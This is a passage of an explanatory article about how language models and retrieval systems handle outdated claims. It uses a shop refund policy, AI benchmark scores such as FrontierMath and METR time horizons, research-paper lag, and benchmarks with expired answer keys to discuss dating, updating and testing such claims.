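3. Search for a successor that was in force on the question date.
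4. Write the answer from the claims that apply, and state what the search did not find.

*Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026) tested a similar division. A language model first listed the possible values from the retrieved text, and a separate stage then applied the rule for choosing the current one. This improved accuracy on simple questions by an average of 10.8 points. Changing only how the system applied the rule added 2.0 points, so most of the gain probably came from the separation. A second test showed no gain, which suggests the method works best when the text clearly marks its versions.

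The wording of the answer depends on what the search found:

| What the model knows | How to write it |
|---|---|
| The claim is durable | In the present tense: "A refund goes to the card you paid with." |
| A newer value applies | The new value with its start date: "The shop has allowed 60 days since 1 March 2025." |
| The old value has ended, but its successor is unknown | In the past tense: "The 30-day limit ended in February 2025. I could not find the new one." |
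| There is no sign of a change | In the past tense with the date: "In January 2021 the shop allowed 30 days. I found no later notice." |
| The figure measures a particular system | In the past tense with the date and the system: "In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on this test." |

Stating an expired claim in the past tense, with its date, makes it accurate again and keeps it from expiring. If the model searched for a later notice and found none, the answer should also list where it looked, unless that is obvious.

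Take the customer whose coat arrived 45 days ago and who asks in December 2026 whether it is too late to return it. A bad answer copies the old page:

> Yes, it is too late. The shop accepts returns within 30 days.

An over-hedged answer avoids the false statement but is of little use:

> An older page mentioned 30 days, but the policy may have changed since. You might also need a form or a receipt. I suggest checking with the shop.

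It treats the form and the receipt as no more certain than the deadline, although only the deadline has expired. It also leaves the customer to do a search that the model could have done. A good answer uses the notice for the deadline and the 2021 page for the procedure, after checking that the form is still available:

> No, you still have 15 days. The shop has allowed 60 days for returns since 1 March 2025. You can fill in the return form and post the coat back with your receipt. The shop will refund the card you paid with. An older page on its website still gives the previous limit of 30 days.

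The last sentence is useful only if the customer may have seen the old page. If the search had not found the notice, the model could still explain the procedure without a warning, since only the time limit would need one. It should give 30 days as the limit in January 2021, say that it found nothing newer, and suggest checking with the shop before giving up on the refund.

### Why not trust the newest document, or the model's memory?

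A new document, such as last week's forum post about refunds, can repeat an old fact, so the simpler rule of trusting the newest document can fail. Yadav measured this problem in a memory system that let each new statement replace an earlier one on the same subject. The system answered 98.5% of 130 questions correctly. After it reread all the old statements, as an AI agent might when reopening an old file, its accuracy fell to 10.8%.

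A guard that blocked the return of retired values brought accuracy back to 97.7%. But it would give the wrong answer if the shop did go back to 30 days. The sequence 30, 60, 30 can mean that the shop changed its rule back or that someone repeated the old one. No method that sees only the values and their order can be right in both cases. The system needs evidence of a change, such as a dated notice from the shop. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also argues against keeping whatever arrived last. Its alternative reduced wrong replacements by 67.8% and 45.3% on two tests, though it left more conflicts undecided.

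Trusting memory instead would prevent stale-document poisoning, but it would also prevent documents from correcting the model. The medical results for Llama-3.1-70B give an idea of the trade-off. Without documents, it answered 64 of 87 questions correctly. With the instruction to follow the document, it answered all 87 correctly from current documents and kept only 6 of its 64 correct answers with outdated ones. If outdated documents never corrected its other answers, and a share *π* of the documents is current, following them pays when

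87*π* + 6(1 − *π*) > 64,

which means that *π* must be above about 72%. Below that, this model would do better to ignore the documents. The right choice therefore depends on the collection.

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove a general version of this. The expected score of any fixed rule is linear in *π*, so a rule that is best for one collection can score lower on another than a system that has the value of *π*. They also show that a large disagreement between document and memory does not by itself show which is right.

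Their own system prompts the model to write down what it knows before answering, and samples these notes several times to see which facts recur. It combines the notes with the document and an estimate of *π*, and answers only if one candidate has a probability above 50%. The score was the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B, the system scored 45.3 and the best existing method scored 29.4, but the system had no advantage where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. The researchers used the true value of *π* in the main comparison, but a real system would have to estimate it.

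That estimate should differ from claim to claim within an old document. If the limit changes once every four years on average, the 30-day figure on the 2021 page has about a 23% chance of still being in force in December 2026. The page's explanation of what a refund is remains as reliable as it was in 2021.

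## Reading old claims about what AI can do

The best score on a hard AI test can change several times a year, while a shop might change its refund period once every four years. A score that a language model takes from a document or its training data may therefore be out of date within months.

Claims about AI are the hardest case for other reasons as well. Nearly everything in a model's training data about language models describes its predecessors. Many writers say "AI" when they tested one product and leave out its name and the test date, which later readers need. People also ask models what they can do, and models' judgments of their own abilities are poor. Mistakes can go unnoticed because someone who hears that AI can't do a job may never try using it for that job.

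### Why "cannot" expires and "did" does not

"System S did X under conditions C" describes a particular time, so it stays true if it was true when written. "AI cannot do X" covers every system under all conditions, including systems that nobody has built yet, so a single success disproves it.

Once an AI system has succeeded at a task, it will always be true that some system has done it, but a claim that no system has succeeded becomes false as soon as one does. This is why an old claim that AI can do a task is safer to reuse than an old claim that it can't.

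Failures are also weaker evidence about ability than successes, because they have more possible causes. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a model called Grok 4 scored 2% on the hardest part in July 2025, but 8 of its 48 attempts ended in network errors or timeouts, which generally counted as wrong answers. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens because they were increasingly running out. The earlier scores therefore partly reflected a limit on the length of each attempt, not just the models' mathematical ability.

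Reported successes also need checking, because a model can guess an answer, take a shortcut or benefit from a marking error. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two problems and adjusted several models' scores, which had been wrong from the start rather than outdated.

A claim that a product can do something also expires when the product is withdrawn. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025. Five months later, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) reported in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that the model had become better at choosing which tasks to accept after experiencing some failures. That is still a correct record of what GPT-4.5 did, but "GPT-4.5 can do this" is of no use to a developer who can't run it.

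Abilities also vary between models, so one system's success is weak evidence about another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering, by 167 to 164. "AI can do X" means that at least one system can, so a user who wants to know whether their own model can do X needs a result for that model.

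Test conditions matter even for a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, measured 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that surrounds a model during a test (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Both scores can be correct, but neither is much use without its test conditions.

| Claim | What would end it |
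|---|---|
| "In July 2025, Grok 4 scored 2% on this test." | Nothing, unless the record was wrong from the start |
| "GPT-4.5 can do X." | The developer withdraws or changes the product |
| "The best AI system scores 6%." | Any system scores higher |
| "AI cannot do X." | Any system does X once |
| "No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop." | An error in the proof |

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. This claim doesn't expire, because the proof covers programs that nobody has written yet. Most claims about the limits of AI have no such proof and rest on a test of the systems that existed at the time.

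A negative result stays correct if it includes its date and conditions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Each system had a budget of $300 per problem and had to write a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored 0%, so it was already false to say that AI can't solve open Erdős problems. The reported scores will still be correct even if AI systems solve all 68 problems next year.

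### From about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months

FrontierMath's hardest part, Tier 4, shows how quickly a negative claim about AI can expire. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its problems. Each writer spent several weeks on a small research project and turned the result into one problem whose answer a program can check. According to henry's 2026 news report, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched Tier 4 on 11 July 2025.

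Five days after the launch, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) put the best score slightly higher, at 6.3%, or 3 of the 48 unpublished problems. Wolf attributes the score to OpenAI's o4-mini, but the headline refers only to "AI". The headline was out of date by the autumn and would mislead anyone who read it without the article, though the sentence about o4-mini is still a fair record.

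| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.3% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original, larger token budget |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original, larger token budget |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Revised |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Revised |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Revised |

The GPT-5 Pro score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the GPT-5.4 Pro score comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, Astra also solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, who wrote the problem, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

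The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 on 12 June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Faulty questions may therefore have caused some of the early failures, but the revision can't explain most of the rise. Even if o4-mini had solved all 12 corrected problems as well as its original three, it would have solved only 15 of the 41 unpublished problems that remain, or 37%. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41. GPT-5.4 Pro had also reached 38% before the revision, although with the larger token budget.

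Another possible explanation is that the models had seen the answers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original version, with their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI. The difference is not statistically significant, and memorised answers would have produced a difference in the opposite direction. This check covers GPT-5.4 Pro but not Astra.

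The scores in the table imply that the record rose at least five times in 14 months, or about once every 2.8 months. If records were broken at a steady rate, the chance of a given record still standing after a year would be *e*^(−12/2.8), or about 1%, compared with about 78% for the shop's refund period. A model that finds a year-old "best score" on an active benchmark should assume that the score has expired and look for the new one. The calculation stops applying once a test is saturated, because the score has almost no room left to rise.

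Even careful estimates of the upper limit on what models can do can expire. In late 2025, Epoch AI argued that less than 70% of the easier part of FrontierMath was within reach of "today's models". The evidence included 32 runs of GPT-5, which together solved only one problem that no other run had solved. This was good evidence about GPT-5, since more attempts were adding almost nothing, but weak evidence about the next generation. Within a year, a model had solved nearly all of the harder part. The original claim is still correct because it is limited to "today's models", but a summary that omits those words would be out of date.

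### Old models in new papers

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far research papers lag behind the best available AI. They searched a large database of academic work for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that tested a named language model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They used a language model to sort the papers and compared a sample of its decisions with human judgements.

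For each paper they calculated

gap = (index of the best model available at the time of the test) − (index of the best model that the paper tested),

using the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate it. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, but only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the researchers could analyse gave a test date. For the others, the researchers usually assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and 3.83 points if they assumed a year.

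In the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. Researchers who record their dates may also choose newer models. Or 180 days may be too short, in which case many models in the other papers were closer to the best when they were tested. The audit can't separate these explanations. The auditors also counted models identified only as "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, which adds more uncertainty. Assigning a version by date instead lowers the overall median to 9.01.

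The gap stayed above zero under every assumption, so the finding that papers tend to lag is secure. The 10.45 figure is much less secure, and a model that quotes it should also mention the 3.52.

For someone reading a paper later, the gap at the time of the test is only the starting point:

gap for the reader = gap at the test + progress since the test.

Testing the newest model delays the problem by about a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. A paper that tested GPT-5 on the day it was released had no gap at first, but about 13 months later it was 16 points behind the best available model. That is a larger gap than the median paper in the audit had when its researchers ran their tests.

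Abstracts can make it hard to notice that a claim about AI is out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of them draw a conclusion about AI in general, and the share is growing. Among abstracts on models that can reason before answering, only 2.2% report whether reasoning was on. Full texts are often behind a paywall, so a search system may retrieve only the abstract. If the abstract says "language models fail at this diagnosis", the model reading it can't determine which model failed, when, or with what settings.

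Gringras and Salahshoor caution that a study of an old model may have reached a conclusion that still holds for new ones. They did not repeat any of the experiments to find out. They tested whether papers with negative conclusions used older models than those with positive ones, and found no clear difference. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with a margin of error that included zero.

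That result counts against the idea that researchers reach pessimistic conclusions because they test especially old models. But even when the models tested are equally old, pessimistic conclusions are more likely to be out of date. If GPT-4 passed an exam in 2023, it is still true that AI can pass it, but if GPT-4 failed, the claim that AI can't pass may have been false for years.

Iacono recommends naming the system and the date, which fixes many such claims. Gringras and Salahshoor also offer a tool, FRONTIERLAG, that takes a paper's identifier and reports how far the paper's models were from the best available. A search system could add that information to the abstract before a language model reads it.

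### What models know about other models

A model that reads an undated claim about AI has to rely on what it learned in training about other systems. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, tested this knowledge in November. They gave a language model an AI system's name, a few public facts about the system and some sample questions from a benchmark, then asked the model to estimate what share of the benchmark's questions the system would answer correctly.

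Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each made estimates for 357 combinations of system and benchmark. All the systems were released before the three models' training cutoffs. Given two systems on the same benchmark, the models picked the higher-scoring one in 77% to 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 64% for always picking the newer system. In a separate test, Claude did almost as well with only the system's name (81.7%) as with its full description (82.0%), so it was mainly drawing on what it had learned about each named system.

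For systems released after the cutoff, this advantage shrinks or disappears. The table shows each model's lead over the release-date rule, in percentage points of pairs ordered correctly.

| Model making the estimates | Systems from before its cutoff | Systems from after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +16 | −7 |
| GPT-4.1 | +14 | +3 |
| GPT-4.1, counting each benchmark equally | +21 | −4 |
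| Claude Opus 5.5 | +16 | +8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +10 | +7 |

The rows use different data and weightings, so only the change within each row is meaningful. Lack of knowledge may not explain the whole drop. A simple statistical formula that used the release date, the developer and clues in the name, such as "mini" or "pro", lost about as much accuracy on the newer systems as the language models did. Newer systems therefore seem harder to rank from names and dates alone.

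Ordering systems correctly is easier than knowing how good they are. A model could correctly rank GPT-6 Astra above o4-mini on FrontierMath Tier 4 and still be wrong about their scores, guessing 8% for one and 5% for the other. Shan and colleagues also measured the size of the errors, using root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight. On one set of public benchmarks, Claude's error was 13 percentage points, compared with 25 for always guessing 50%. In a pilot with 13 cases involving systems from June 2026 onwards, Claude did hardly better than the constant guess, with an error of 30 points compared with 32. These figures don't show whether Claude expected too little or too much of the new systems, because root-mean-square error ignores the direction of a miss.

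Language models seem likely to mistake old limits of AI for current ones, because they repeat outdated facts about other subjects and were trained on many abstracts about what "AI" can't do. But no published experiment appears to have tested this directly, measured how often it happens, or checked whether giving the model today's date helps.

There is some indirect evidence that models repeat what people have written about AI. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over humanity's future. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. AI researchers' answers to the same question in a 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing their training data, including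 published surveys. Newer models didn't give clearly higher or lower estimates than older ones. However, nobody knows the right answer, so the study can't show that any estimate is out of date.

### Models overestimate their own success

Barkan and colleagues gave models 1,140 short programming tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success on each before attempting it. Every model they tested overestimated how many tasks it would solve. This is the opposite of what might be expected if models only repeated old text about the limits of AI.

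Most of the models still did better than chance at telling easier tasks from harder ones. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine programming jobs in a row. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, so a job with a probability of success *p* has an expected profit of

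*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 dollars.

The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. Accepting every job therefore earns nothing on average, but a model that puts its chance of success at 70% expects to earn 40 cents per job and accepts. The models' decisions mostly made sense given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. After seeing their own failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 accepted fewer jobs and earned more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. All the models remained somewhat overconfident.

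On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so newer models may be more or less overconfident. The researchers also turned reasoning off in the first two experiments, to stop models from solving a task before estimating their chances of success.

A model could underestimate AI in general and overestimate its own work in the same conversation. It might tell a user that AI can't reliably fix software bugs, because it has read this in many papers from 2024, and then express too much confidence in a fix of its own. The first claim is about AI in general and comes from old text, while the second is about the specific task the model is working on.

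Telling a model to assume that AI is better than its training data suggests might correct the first error but make the second worse. It would be safer to handle them separately. For a question about AI in general, the model should look for recent test results. If the question is whether it can do a particular task itself, and failure would do little harm, it should try the task and check the result. Otherwise, its record on similar tasks is better evidence than its prediction.

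### Rates of progress expire too

When no recent result is available, a model might take an old figure and add the expected progress since then. The evaluation group METR publishes a measure that seems well suited to this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

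In March 2025, METR put the longest horizon at about one hour and reported that horizons had been doubling about every 7 months. If the horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*).

From March 2025 to November 2026 is 20 months. With the 2025 doubling time of 7 months, the formula gives 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). With that rate, the same formula and starting figure give 2^(20/3.6), or about 47 hours, which is more than six times the first forecast.

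METR's measurement in November 2026 was up to 27 hours. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months on average, so the old rate was far too slow, and the new one is too fast when applied to the whole period.

The old rate was already too slow by late 2025. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode about METR's method, cites a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Projecting from March to that November gives 2.2 hours at the 7-month doubling rate and 4.7 hours at the 3.6-month rate.

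METR changed the tasks, so these figures don't lie on a single well-measured curve. The original tasks mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR (2026), so they could not have measured a horizon of 27 hours properly. The newer tasks are longer and harder, which may explain part of the difference between 27 and 47.

The estimates of human time also add uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same applied to the 27-hour figure, the true value could be from about 12 to 62 hours. That range includes the forecast of 47 hours but not the forecast of 7.

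An error in the rate distorts a forecast more than an error in the starting point. If the horizon in March 2025 had really been 50 minutes, every forecast would be a fifth too high, no matter how far ahead. The effect of a wrong rate grows with time. Forecasts from the two rates differ by a factor of 6.5 after 20 months and by a factor of about 42 after 40.

The claim that "horizons double every 7 months" has therefore expired just as an old top score has, even though it looks like a general law. The formula still works with a newer rate.

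A current horizon also doesn't directly measure what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that real work is much messier than test tasks. The comparison doesn't contradict METR's 27 hours, because it uses projected horizons and a stricter success rate. But it is a reason not to read that number as "AI can now do any job that takes a person 27 hours".

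A model should use a recent measurement if it can find one. If it has to extrapolate, it should say when the starting figure and the growth rate were measured, and try a second plausible rate. A model that knew only METR's 2025 paper could have said in November 2026: "In March 2025, the horizon on METR's tasks was about an hour. At the rate METR reported then, it would now be about 7 hours, and if progress has sped up it could be several times longer."

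## Testing whether a system handles old sources well

A change that stops a system from repeating old facts can also make it ignore good sources, so developers need to measure both effects. A good test gives separate scores for replacing expired facts, keeping ideas that still hold, and following valid evidence that contradicts the system's memory. These scores mean little if the answer key is wrong, which can happen when the key itself goes out of date.

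### Answer keys that have expired

SelfAware, a set of test questions from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India loses a point. In *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), Jiang, Chang and colleagues measured how common this problem is in five popular tests of factual knowledge.

A language model first picked out the questions whose answers can change. A program then looked up each answer on Wikipedia. If Wikipedia wasn't enough, the program split the question into smaller ones and searched the wider web. As of July 2025, the answer key differed from the program's answer on 24% to 64% of these changeable questions, depending on the test.

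Only 2% to 20% of the questions in each test have answers that can change, so the disagreements affect about 1% to 9% of all questions. Some of the disagreements are the program's own mistakes, since people who checked 105 of its answers found about 90% accurate. The 64% figure is especially doubtful because it comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where random answers would disagree with the key only half the time.

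The researchers then compared the answers of eight models with both the key and the current information:

temporal alignment gap = temporal accuracy − benchmark fidelity

Temporal accuracy is the share of a model's answers that match current information, and benchmark fidelity is the share that match the benchmark's answer key. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the answers to 30 of them have changed since the key was written. A model gets 50 of the 70 unchanged questions right. On the other 30, it gives the new answer 18 times and the old one 8 times. Its temporal accuracy is 68% and its benchmark fidelity is 58%, a gap of +10 points. The unchanged questions count equally toward both scores, so a positive gap means that the model gives new answers more often than old ones.

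The gap was positive in 70% of the comparisons, but old passages could reverse it. Each BoolQ question comes with a supporting passage. Qwen2.5-7B's gap was +2.67 points without the passages and −12.22 points with them. The doubts about BoolQ apply here too, but the result fits other evidence that outdated documents make models revert to old answers.

Giving a test a fixed date reduces the problem of its answers going out of date. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) built a test around Vietnam's reform of 1 July 2025, which reduced the number of provinces from 63 to 34. The answers describe the country on that date. Later reforms have already made four of the answers out of date, but those four are still correct for 1 July 2025. New versions will use newer official sources, and the old versions will stay unchanged.

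*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) recommends rerunning the old questions on each new model and reporting results on any new questions separately. Otherwise, a change in the score might only mean that the new questions are easier or harder.

### Medical questions whose answers have changed

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, built a test called MedRevQA from Cochrane reviews, which combine the available evidence on a medical question. It contains 16,501 questions, each with a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". A language model wrote the questions and assigned the verdicts. In a sample of 100, two annotators found 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct.

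Cochrane updates many of its reviews, and the verdict changed for 512 questions. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but a 2019 update found that they may reduce the risk. These 512 questions form a second test, MedChangeQA, and the annotators checked every verdict in it.

Eight models answered the changed questions from memory and gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. This result is weak evidence for Vladika and colleagues' conclusion that all eight rely on outdated knowledge, because random guessing among the three possible verdicts would produce the outdated one a third of the time. A program that always answered "supported" would give the current verdict 43% of the time and the outdated one 30% of the time, which is less often than any of the eight models.

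The full set gives better evidence. The average score of five models was lower on questions from every year after 2016 than on those from any earlier year. The titles of older reviews also appear more often in the training data of OLMo 2, one of the tested models. This supports the idea that models favour old facts because people have written about them more, although the researchers did not check whether title counts predict individual errors.

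*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can match a recommendation to its date. Its 721 multiple-choice questions cover differences between older and newer versions of medical guidelines. The options for each question are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time.

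The researchers then changed the year in each question so that the older recommendation became the right answer. The models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level. Search tools helped only partly. Without search, GPT-5 scored 79.7% on current recommendations and 37.7% on older ones. One tool raised these scores to 85.3% and 51.9%, while another lowered the first to 76.6% and raised the second to 43.6%. A test limited to current guidelines would have missed most of this weakness.

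In another experiment, the researchers asked, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether the old and new recommendations applied. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in only 3.6% of cases. This sounds worse than it is, because a case counts as correct only if all 54 answers are right (two recommendations in each of 27 years). A model that got each answer right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 54 right in 6% of cases. The published percentages suggest that there were only 55 cases. It's also unclear what the right answer is for years before the older guideline came out.

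### Court decisions and customs rules

*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court decisions in which the later decision overruled the earlier one. Each model received the full text of the later decision and had to identify what that decision had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 73% correct. GPT-5 got 71% correct overall and 82% for decisions since 1954, but only 35% for those from 1810 to 1881, a group of just 17 pairs.

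The researchers also named both decisions and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. GPT-5 correctly answered yes in 75% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 42%. As a control, they swapped the names, which made the right answer "false" every time, and both models scored 100%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can pass this control just by comparing the dates. A program that always answers "false" would also pass. A better control would name an earlier decision that the later one discusses but does not overrule.

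*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi et al., 2026) tested nine models on 3,050 questions about Bangladeshi customs rules from 1969 to 2025. Each amendment specifies what it replaces and when it takes effect, so the right answer depends on the question date. Even with the relevant documents in the prompt, the best model averaged only 68.5% across eight kinds of task. When the prompt also included a misleading passage based on the wrong version of a rule, no model answered more than 28% of the questions correctly, though that task has only 116 questions.

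Another task shows why a test must include claims that still hold. Researchers altered a detail in about half of a set of statements about the rules, and models had to decide whether each statement was accurate. Without documents, GPT-5.2 caught 92% of the altered statements, so it would have looked excellent on a test that contained only those. But it judged only 59% of all the statements correctly, which implies that it also rejected about three quarters of the accurate ones. With the relevant documents, it still rejected more than a third of the accurate statements.

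### What published tests leave out

Researchers have tested models on unchanged facts alongside changed ones for years. *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (2021) measures whether a model that learns new facts keeps the old ones that are still true. *Carpe Diem* (2023) added a test of whether models forget outdated answers. Phan and Nguyen compared 11 sets of questions and found that only three, including their own, test for both unchanged facts and outdated answers.

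Separate scores for changed and stable facts matter because updating a model can damage its other knowledge. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several ways of changing a model's weights. Scores on changed facts and stable facts moved in opposite directions for all but one of these methods.

These tests measure whether a model retains unchanged facts, such as which province a town is in, but not whether it can still use a definition, a procedure or an argument from a document that also contains expired figures.

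The closest published test is ChronoEvo, which Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. Models received an old medical recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, and had to write the current recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of 14 models, recognised the change in 98.0% of 1,709 cases but included every important part of it in only 77.9%.

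Incomplete answers did not usually repeat old advice. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gave incomplete answers in 41.5% of cases but kept outdated guidance in only 5.9%. Telling it to prioritise the new evidence reduced the rate of outdated guidance to 4.3% without clearly making the answers more complete. Two doctors reviewed 300 of the answers, found 144 incomplete and judged 61 of those clinically wrong.

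ChronoEvo measures whether a model includes everything that changed, but it has no separate score for the parts of the old guideline that still hold. The best model scored 61% on Sobhani and colleagues' questions about why rules changed, but those questions are also about what changed. No published benchmark appears to score both whether a model updates a document's facts and whether it keeps the ideas that still hold.

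### A test with three parts

A developer could build such a test from pairs of documents like the 2021 refund page and the 2025 notice:

1. Match each old document with a newer one on the same subject. Mark which claims the newer one replaces and which still hold.
2. Ask every question without any documents, to find out what the model already knows.
3. Provide both documents and ask about a fact that has changed.
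4. Keep the documents the same and ask about that fact at two question dates, one before the change and one after.
5. Ask a control question about something that still holds and appears only in the old document.

For the refund example, the questions could be:

| Question, with both documents provided | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How long does the shop allow for returns in December 2026? | 60 days | Replacing an expired fact |
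| How long did it allow in August 2024? | 30 days | Using the question date |
| What do I need to enclose with the item? | The receipt | Keeping a procedure |
| What is the earliest I can buy a present that someone can return on 26 December 2026? | 27 October | Applying an old rule to a new figure |

The last question is the hardest because the model must combine the rule from the old page with the refund period from the notice. A model that wrongly answers 26 November has kept the rule but used the expired refund period, while one that can't give a date may have lost the rule.

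The second question detects systems that always give the newest value. Ahmed and colleagues base their applicability gap on a similar comparison between two question dates. How a question specifies the date also matters. Phan and Nguyen found 20 models with information about Vietnam's reform, but 14 of them gave only the new province in at most 11% of answers to undated questions about old addresses. Adding a date to the question raised that share to as much as 100%. A test should therefore use the same wording and system prompt as the finished product.

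To test whether a system follows valid evidence, the developer can give it the new notice alone and ask questions that it got wrong without documents. The developer needs this score because a prompt meant to make a model more cautious can lower its accuracy even when the evidence is valid. Lai and Huang tested a prompt that told models to check whether a passage was reliable, then answer from it or decline. On older events, o4-mini's accuracy with true passages fell from 85.8% to 64.2%. The model also accepted the claims in false passages more often, with the rate rising from 33.9% to 87.0%. The false passages were invented rather than outdated, but a prompt about old documents could have similar effects.

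Suppose a developer tests two systems on 100 document pairs, with one question about a changed fact and one about a lasting idea for each pair. These results are invented:

| System | Updating facts | Keeping ideas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| B | 40% | 95% | 67.5% |

System A may be discarding old documents, and system B may be trusting them too much. They have the same average score but need opposite fixes. Counting only the pairs where both answers are right doesn't distinguish them either, because that count must be between 35 and 40 for both systems. The developer should therefore report the score for updating facts separately from the score for keeping ideas.

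Developers can also use separate scores to choose a system for a particular use. If 90% of customers' questions are about facts that have changed, system A will answer 89.5% of all questions correctly and system B only 45.5%.

The developer should also record which documents the search step found. Poikarayil and colleagues recommend checking separately whether a system finds the latest evidence, whether it also finds outdated evidence, and which the model uses. If system A's search never finds the 2021 page, a better prompt won't help it explain the procedure.

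### How a test can mislead

A model can sometimes get the right answer without using the document properly. "What is a refund?" is a poor control question because a model can answer it from general knowledge. Clues in the text can also reveal the answer. When Yadav removed an "outdated" marker from an earlier test, accuracy fell by 14 and 18 points for two ordinary systems, but by only 4 points for the one designed to track time. Phan and Nguyen found 779 questions that contained the new name needed for the answer and removed them from their main comparison of changed and unchanged places.

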